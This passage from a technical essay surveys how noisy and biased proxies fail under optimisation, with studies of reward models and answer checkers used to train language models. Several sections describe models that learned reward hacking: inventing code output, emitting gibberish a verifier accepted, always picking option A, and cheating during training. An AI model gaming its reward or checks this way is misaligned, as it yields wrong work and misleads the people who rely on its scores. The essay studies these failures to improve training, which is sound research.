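Reducing noise for only some options can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues imagine a goal value that follows a standard normal distribution, with normal error of variance 4 when the value is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. If every option had this much noise, raising the cut-off would increase the average goal value of the selected options without limit. When the best and worst options are measured perfectly, the average approaches a limit, because nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre options with large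 errors. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1. Mediocre options with goal values close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, and smaller errors are more likely when noise is normal.

### Chance mistakes that a model learns

Suppose the hasty examiner gives a weak essay 95 by mistake. If his errors are frozen, every copy of that essay will also get 95, so pupils can learn which texts he overrates and submit those.

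Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes how a powerful agent that optimises a fixed proxy implicitly seeks out the places where the proxy is higher than the goal. This happens whether the errors are systematic or random, as long as they stay in the same places.

Random mistakes in training labels can cause systematic errors in a reward model. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. If 100 comparisons show whether a particular phrase improves an answer, most of their labels will almost certainly be right, and the mistakes will do little harm. But if only three comparisons bear on the question, there is a 16% chance that most of their labels are wrong. A reward model that learns from those three may then overrate every answer that contains the phrase.

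Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with noisy labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels at random, because human judges often disagree on about that share of pairs. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and then used them to select among up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

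Choosing answers by the average score of the five models worked well with clean labels, and the gold score didn't fall. With the noisy labels, the gold score fell under strong selection. Averaging removes errors that differ between the models, but not a mistake that all five learned from the same wrong labels.

Two more cautious rules prevented the fall in both versions. One used the lowest of the five models' scores, and the other subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Neither could have helped if all five models had made exactly the same errors, so at least some of the damage must have come from answers they scored differently. The experiment shows that label noise can make over-optimisation worse, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from shared errors.

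The cautious rules also helped with reinforcement learning, although they needed a small KL penalty of weight 0.01 to prevent the fall completely. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty of weight 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These models were small by current standards. Larger experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which also included noisy labels, suggest that more data can still improve the result, as expected if the mistakes partly cancel out.

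### When someone has to be paid to bear the noise

Economists have studied a similar choice between performance measures for employees. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes each measure by its distortion and risk, which correspond roughly to bias and noise. In a simple model with these two parameters, the reversal is in the opposite direction, and noise does the most harm when incentives are strong.

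Suppose a worker divides her effort among several tasks. We can represent her effort as an arrow whose direction shows the mix of tasks and whose length shows how hard she works. The employer's goal and the performance measure rise fastest in different directions, separated by an angle θ. Each rises by one unit per unit of effort in its own best direction. Effort of length a costs the worker a²/2.

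She receives a fixed salary plus b for each unit of measured performance, so b is the strength of the incentive. Her best response is to work in the direction that the measure rewards, with effort b. This raises the goal by b·cos θ and costs her b²/2. If the measure also contains normal noise with variance s², her pay becomes uncertain. A worker with constant risk aversion r then needs extra pay of r·b²s²/2 to accept the job. The total benefit to employer and worker is the gain in the goal minus the costs of effort and risk:

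noisy measure with no distortion: b − b²(1 + r·s²)/2

exact measure with distortion: b·cos θ − b²/2

The noisy measure is better only if

b < 2(1 − cos θ)/(r·s²)

For example, if cos θ = 0.8 and r·s² = 1, the two measures change places at b = 0.4.

| Incentive strength b | Noisy, undistorted measure | Exact, distorted measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
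| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The distorted measure wastes a constant share of the worker's effort, so the loss grows in proportion to b. With the noisy measure, the cost of risk grows with the square of b and eventually exceeds that loss. If the employer can choose b separately for each measure, the best value is 0.5 for the noisy measure and 0.8 for the distorted one. The distorted measure then gives the higher benefit, 0.32 against 0.25.

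Noise matters in this model only because the worker dislikes uncertain pay. It never leads to a worse choice, because nobody selects on the noisy results. If she were indifferent to risk, r would be zero and the undistorted measure would be better at every incentive strength. The reversal also depends on a mild form of distortion, which misdirects the same share of effort however strong the incentive is. If strong incentives led workers to discover new ways to raise the measure without helping the employer, the loss from distortion could grow faster than the cost of risk.

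The evidence that noise limits incentives in practice is weak. As *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) explains, the standard test is whether employers use less incentive pay where outcomes are more uncertain. Studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising have not confirmed this pattern, and some have found the opposite.

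## Training: errors a system can learn to trigger

Training changes a language model so that it produces more answers of whatever kind scored well, much as workers who are paid by results change what they do to raise the measured results. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its answers.

Suppose the same pupils write an essay every week, see their marks, and do more of whatever seems to earn high ones. The careful examiner gives extra marks for length every week, so her pupils learn to pad. The hasty examiner also gives undeserved marks, but a pupil who gets ten extra by luck can't get them again by writing the same kind of essay. Over many weeks, only better writing raises his pupils' average marks.

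Padding an answer is causal Goodhart because it raises the proxy but not the goal. In the formula U = V + b(x) + e, the proxy score U is the sum of the true value V, a bias b(x) that depends on the answer, and random noise e. Training can raise the average score by raising V or b(x), but it can't raise the average of e, which is zero whatever the system produces. Best-of-n can pick an answer because of one lucky score, but luck averages out in training, which uses scores from many answers. A system can learn to exploit noise only if the noise is frozen, meaning that the same answer gets the same error every time.

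Training can also make a rare property common quickly. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a property that earns undeserved reward, and each training step raises the odds of that property by 10%. After 97 steps, half of all answers have it. Best-of-n would need about 6,900 candidates to choose such an answer half the time.

### How random mistakes weaken the learning signal

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with an automatic checker, which compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's program against tests. The checker gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers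 with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose both kinds of mistake are random, and the model answers correctly with probability a. The average rewards are then

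right answer: 1 − FNR

wrong answer: FPR

whole group: FPR + J·a, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Subtracting the group average gives the average advantage before any division:

right answer: J(1 − a)

wrong answer: −J·a

With a perfect checker, J is 1 and these are 1 − a and −a. Random mistakes multiply both by J. If J is positive, right answers still become more common, but more slowly. If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness and the model drifts. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

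J can be positive even when most of the checker's verdicts are mistaken. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.3. If the model is right 10% of the time, 45% of the verdicts are correct, but right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers w changes at the rate

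dw/dt = −η·(J/σ)·w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model ends up always right or always wrong. The amount of noise affects only how long this takes.

By one estimate, a checker with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one when about half the answers are right. The delay grows as more answers become right. If FPR and FNR are both 25%, learning is about nine times slower than with a perfect checker once 99% of answers are right.

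To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
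| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether a model with a noisy checker would eventually catch up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, possibly because of the division by σ. When the model is right about 13% of the time, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, which makes J/σ 1.6. The checker with only false positives accepts 74%, which makes J/σ 0.7. At high accuracy the order reverses, so neither kind of random mistake is always more harmful.

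### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers earned nothing. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, training failed.

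With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. One reason may be that the model already had most of the ability it needed. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 70.21%, which suggests that most of the gain on this test did not depend on learning which answers were right. The phrase reward was a biased proxy that worked well at first, but accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it hit the length limit before giving an answer.

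Other models tolerate much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama3.1-8B gained little at mathematics from unreliable rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the answers were corrupted. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they memorised the wrong answers.

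*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. The theory predicts no systematic gain from random rewards. The model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the same Qwen model clearly improved only with correct rewards. Lv and colleagues used the general Qwen model, not the mathematical one, so this doesn't refute their result, but it is a reason to test on newer problems.

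Random errors can also lower the final accuracy. They slow training, and a developer may stop after a fixed number of steps, before the model has caught up. Accuracy can also suffer when training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. Training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Rad and colleagues show that because noise weakens the push, the model settles at a lower accuracy, however long training continues.

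Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri's experiments, which had a fixed budget and a KL penalty. Those runs left out a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update. Restoring it raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the noise may not explain the whole loss.

Researchers also disagree about which random flips do the most harm. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected flipping individual answers to do little more than slow learning. In Plesner's experiments, which the survey also covers, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

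### Errors that depend on the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a model could learn to trigger. They chose a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, so they could track true accuracy throughout training. Their main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. At each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.

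The researchers started with a correct checker and added one type of error at a time. Some errors were random. Others made the checker reject right answers in a common format, accept wrong answers that were close to the truth, or accept any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives the share of new questions each trained model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
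|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%, with the same sampling setting as in training. The "python" error therefore left both models far worse than when they started.

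Egashira and colleagues call the three harmful patterns delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level of clean training. In a plateau, it stops rising below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

The checker that accepted near misses shows how a plateau arises. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model produced. Nearly all the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so their advantages were close to zero and the model had almost nothing to learn from.

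The "python" runs collapsed because, along with the word, the models learned to write code that they could not run and to make up its output. In the "Certainly" runs, the models mostly put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic, which did much less damage.

This can happen even though J never falls below zero. As a simplified example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions in plain words and gets 22% of those right. It answers the other 10% with code and gets 2% right. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts every answer with code, even when wrong. Overall, it accepts only 12% of wrong answers, so J is 0.88, and random errors at that rate would hardly slow training.

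But an answer with code always earns the reward, while a plain one earns it 22% of the time, so training makes code more common. If nothing else changes, every answer eventually contains code, and accuracy falls from 20% to 2%. By then the checker accepts every answer, so J is zero and the reward can't reverse the change. If the answers with code had been right 60% of the time, the same process would have raised accuracy to 60% and left it there.

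### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

In practice, a model also gets better at ordinary arithmetic while it learns the trigger, so the outcome depends on how the two develop together. Egashira and colleagues identified two properties of a trigger that help predict the result. The first is how often it appears in the model's answers before training. The second is its conditional advantage, the average advantage of the answers that contain it when a correct checker assigns the rewards. This is positive if those answers tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question, and negative if worse.

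To test these predictors, they used three-word phrases as triggers and trained OLMo separately for each one. They tried all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
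| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. Rare ones usually faded, because training also rewarded right answers, which seldom contained them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers, even if rare at first, and led to a plateau.

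Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product does not rank these four cases correctly. It is −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify", 0.011 for "add the first" and 0.033 for "to the result". Accuracy is highest for "let me verify" and lower where the product is smaller or larger. The two factors are more informative when considered separately.

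Neither number measures how often the checker is wrong. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random left Qwen at 82.2%, while the "python" checker, which at first made very few mistakes, left it at 0.6%. Removing some of a checker's errors can even make the result worse. When the researchers made the near-miss checker accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the one-sided error taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

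A systematic error does less harm if the model has trouble triggering it. One checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most runs with this checker, the false positive rate stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

How consistently the trigger works also matters. When the "python" checker accepted the trigger only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model stopped using the trigger to gain reward, and training was almost as good as with a correct checker. A likely reason is that right answers always earned the reward, so they became the better choice once the model could produce them reliably.

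The three patterns also appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds, and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the task was simple and the errors were artificial. Calculating conditional advantage also requires a correct checker, which developers often lack.

Using a correct checker at every tenth step turned most plateaus into temporary delays, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger, but learned to do so alongside correct work.

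### Why false negatives usually do less harm

If a checker's only errors are false negatives, every answer it rewards is correct. A model can learn to avoid the kinds of correct answer that the checker rejects, and it loses little if other kinds are available. With false positives, some wrong answers earn the full reward, so a model can reach the highest score without solving the task.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. OLMo learned to write English that the language detector did not classify as English. Both models took longer to improve, but neither collapsed.

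False negatives can still lower final accuracy. If a checker rejects every right answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there. Ordinary mistakes can also lower it. Gupta and Joshi report that in Xu's experiments, a rule-based checker that rejected some right answers slowed early learning and led to a final score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second checker corrected those mistakes.

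### A reward that is always correct

Training can go wrong even if the checker makes no mistakes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. A model could earn every reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. The reward was correct each time, so the false positive and false negative rates were zero and J was 1.

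Models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were trained on 1,266 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at A, then tested on 135 others with the options shuffled. Other copies of the models were trained on the same 1,266 questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 67% of the time after shuffled training. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A on 99% of the test questions and was right about 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after shuffled training and 31% after training with the answer always at A. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely relied on the shortcut of choosing A.

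Some models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right answer but chose the wrong option on 66% of the test questions, according to a language model that judged its written reasoning. A stricter check, based only on the final number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. After shuffled training, the two figures were 6% and 0%.

The bias towards A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models this way for 200 more steps. Some recovered almost fully, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

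In this experiment, the proxy and the goal agreed on every training example and disagreed only when the answer options changed position, so measuring the checker's errors on the training questions could not have revealed the problem. However, the perfect link between position and correctness is an extreme case. In the first stage of training, the model also had to answer with a letter and no reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

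### How general the pattern is

The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey broadly support the distinction between errors a model can trigger and errors it can't. In one study, false positives from faulty program tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit them. In another, ten training runs used the same language-model judge, and five collapsed after the model came across an output that the judge wrongly accepted.

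Errors can do harm even when a model can't trigger them. Zhu and Kang trained models on answer keys that contained the models' own wrong answers. The average score across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were actually right.

A model that tolerates random errors well may also be more likely to find systematic ones. In Khalifa's experiments, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B, which had coped badly with reversed rewards, cheated little or not at all.

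The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies but not their size, because the models and training budgets differ too much. They found no studies that trained agents to carry out long tasks, and no theory of errors a model can learn to trigger that is comparable to the one for J.

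Most published error rates also come from a fixed set of answers, while a checker used in training judges answers that keep changing. In one study that didn't involve training, a checker with no answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If the same happens during training, a checker could become less reliable as the model improves, even if the model never learns to trigger a particular error.

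## Measured cases in which the more accurate proxy ended up worse

A direct test of the claim would give the same options to a purely noisy proxy and a purely biased one and compare the results as optimisation grew stronger. No published study appears to have done this with proxies that people use in practice. The experiments with injected checker errors came closest, but the researchers designed those errors. For real proxies, the nearest evidence comes from checkers of mathematical answers, reward models used in training, and computer searches for drug molecules.

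### Strict and lenient checkers of mathematical answers

A rule-based checker uses hand-written rules to compare a model's final answer with the answer key. It can treat equivalent answers as different, such as 45° and π/4, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. A model-based checker uses a language model to compare the answers' meanings, which works better for unusual formats.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared both kinds, first on fixed sets of answers and then in training. For the fixed sets, they had language models answer 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to judge which answers matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with two people's.

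Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. On answers by one strong model, three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Their recall ranged from 78% to 95% and was lower for harder problems and stronger models. On a collection of general science questions, the best of the three had a recall of only 58%.

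For most of the training runs, Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds by having a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. This recovers right answers that the rules missed, but it may also accept wrong ones. For the recheck, they tried a small language model, a version of it they fine-tuned to judge answers, and a published checker called general-verifier. The table gives precision and recall on two of the collections.

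| Checker | Precision, DeepscaleR | Recall, DeepscaleR | Precision, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Rules and small model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned small model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Rules and general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The fine-tuned checker has a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than the rules on both collections, with 97.8% versus 96.4% on DeepscaleR and 94.6% versus 92.9% on Skywork-OR1.

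Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with these checkers, without a KL penalty. The next table gives its average score on six mathematics tests after training on DeepscaleR or Skywork-OR1, and its score on a science test after training on the science questions. Each trained model's score is the highest from its run.

| Checker used in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science questions |
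|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and small model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

With the fine-tuned checker, the reward stopped tracking true accuracy after about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, 400 on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions. On DeepscaleR, the reward jumped while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply and the test scores collapsed. The model had learned to reply with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long gibberish, and the checker accepted both.

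The order changed most clearly in the DeepscaleR runs. The run with the fine-tuned checker peaked at 55.6, above the rules-only run's best score of 55.0, but was far behind after the collapse. The 0.6-point lead is small enough to be chance. On Skywork-OR1, the more accurate checker lost by 3.2 points even when each run is judged by its best score.

The fixed sets did not reveal the weakness because they contained ordinary attempts at the problems, not answers consisting of a single bracket. When Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answer on 471 problems, the fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of the answers that were only an empty symbol. The same checker accepted 23.6% before fine-tuning, yet the model trained with that version did not exploit the weakness. The researchers suspect that the model was not capable enough to find it.

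Some of the more accurate checkers also did well in training. General-verifier was the most accurate checker on the fixed sets and beat the rules in all three training comparisons. Another published checker, xVerify-3B-Ia, was also more accurate than the fine-tuned one when combined with the rules. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and it accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of nonsense answer. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. After 550 steps, the model trained with it scored 21.7 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 15.3 for the best checkpoint trained with rules alone.

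This case fits the contrast between noise and bias only partly. The rules also make systematic errors, because they reject right answers in particular formats and return the same verdict every time. In the fixed tests, the fine-tuned checker chose its words partly at random, so if either checker was noisy, it was the fine-tuned one, which ended up worse. The direction of the errors matters more. When the rules err, they mostly reject right answers, while the fine-tuned checker also accepts wrong answers that a model can learn to produce.

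### Why false acceptances set a ceiling

The direction of a checker's errors can be enough to make the more accurate checker the worse one to use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right. Checker A accepts 60% of right answers and no wrong ones, so its verdict is correct for 88% of answers. Checker B accepts 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its verdict is correct for 95.9%. We draw n answers and pick one at random from those the checker accepts, or from all n if it accepts none.

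Checker A rejects any one answer with probability 0.82, so it rejects all n with probability 0.82ⁿ. The pick is then right only 15% of the time, and otherwise it is always right. Checker B rejects all n answers with probability 0.671ⁿ. If it does, the pick is right about 1% of the time, and otherwise it is right 89.4% of the time. The chances of picking a right answer are therefore

A: 1 − 0.854 × 0.82ⁿ

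B: 0.894 − 0.885 × 0.671ⁿ

| n | Checker A (88% accurate) | Checker B (95.9% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| 9 | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 89.3% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 89.4% |

B leads up to n = 9 answers, and A leads from n = 10. When n is small, the main risk is that the checker accepts none of the answers, which happens more often with A. As n grows, both checkers nearly always accept at least one answer, so the result depends on the share of accepted answers that are right. For B that share is 89.4%, and drawing more answers can't raise it.

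Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, proved both halves of this result. If a checker accepts every right answer and a share α of wrong ones, and a share p of all answers is right, the success rate of best-of-n approaches

p/(p + (1 − p)α)

which is below 1 whenever α is above zero. If the checker's only errors are false negatives, the success rate approaches 1, and the errors only make it take longer.

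The table and the theorem apply whether or not the errors are random. Checker A could reject right answers because of their format or at random, and the figures would be the same. Randomness matters when the check can be repeated. If B's errors are redrawn each time, we could accept only answers that pass three checks in a row. B would then accept 94% of right answers but only one wrong answer in 8,000, and the ceiling would rise above 99.9%. If its errors are frozen or systematic, three checks give the same result as one and the ceiling stays at 89.4%.

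Training can give the opposite order. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.6 for A and 0.93 for B. According to the theory of random checker errors, a model would learn faster with B from this starting point, and training with either checker would eventually produce a model that is always right. B falls behind in training only if the model can learn which wrong answers B accepts, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the fine-tuned checker.

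Learned checkers seem biased towards acceptance. Agrawal and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled solutions, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because a single mistake makes a whole solution wrong.

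A benchmark's overall score can hide this leaning. Qwen-PRM-7B scored 65.5 on PRMBench, a test of such models, while GenPRM-7B scored 50.5, recognising only 52% of correct steps but 74% of incorrect ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each model's step-level rates applied to whole answers and 30% of the answers were right. Picking among accepted answers would then succeed at most 37% of the time with Qwen-PRM-7B and 46% with GenPRM-7B. GenPRM-7B would have the higher ceiling despite its lower benchmark score, though both ceilings are poor.

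### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

When two proxies swap rank during training, the reason may be that the model learns more slowly from one of them, rather than noise or bias.

Suppose a model writes a good answer and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, so best-of-n gives the same result with either. But in training, the push towards the good answer is proportional to the gap between the scores, so training is a hundred times slower with the first reward model.

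*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in general. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how widely the reward model's scores differ among the answers that the model in training is likely to write. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

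Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, and developers often rescale scores for this reason. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem if a reward model uses most of its range to separate answers that the language model rarely writes. A reward model can also have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so the better of two reward models can depend on the language model being trained.

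In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues show that, for any starting model, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. For example, a reward model might put the best of 100 possible answers first but rank the other 99 in reverse order. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, an accuracy of 2%. But if it gave the best answer a much higher score than the rest, training would still reach that answer quickly.

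The proof of this second theorem assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each answer separately and that training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the same conclusion. In some of them, training on a proxy gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were further apart.

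Score spacing matters for any comparison that counts training steps. A flawed proxy with widely spaced scores may lead early on, and a sound proxy with closely spaced scores may overtake it later. The two curves would cross much as they do for a biased and a noisy proxy, even if the slower proxy had no random error. Random checker errors also slow training, which makes the effects of noise and score spacing harder to separate.

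Comparing the proxy's score with the true reward helps to distinguish slow learning from exploitation of the proxy's errors. Both rise slowly when learning is merely slow, but when the model is exploiting an error, the proxy's score rises while the true reward stalls or falls. The fine-tuned checker in the mathematics experiments shows the second pattern, so slow learning can't explain the collapse. It could explain cases in which a model trained with an accurate reward model is merely behind when training stops.

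An error in the reward can make the true reward rise faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classes reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on that speed. In the simplest version of its model, the push that training gives an answer equals the answer's probability multiplied by its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model writes a poor answer worth 0 with probability 89%, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with probability 10%, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%. The average reward is 0.06. Training pushes each answer by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094 for the excellent one. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, even though every reward is correct. If a proxy wrongly gives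 the mediocre answer 0, the average reward drops to 0.01, and training makes only the excellent answer more likely.

Shang and colleagues proved that a model can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If mediocre answers are more common than the best answer at the start, an error that gives them a low reward can speed up learning. For the same reason, giving partial credit for partly correct work can slow training.

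The result on benign errors bears more directly on how structural error stays hidden. Errors on answers that the model rarely writes have little effect on training if the starting probability of those answers is below a limit, which shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one, although the theorem only guarantees safety below the limit and doesn't predict harm above it.

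The theory assumes a single prompt and a simple kind of model. Shang and colleagues also used the theory to design new measures of reward model quality, which weight each misranked pair by its expected harm. With Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Searching billions of molecules

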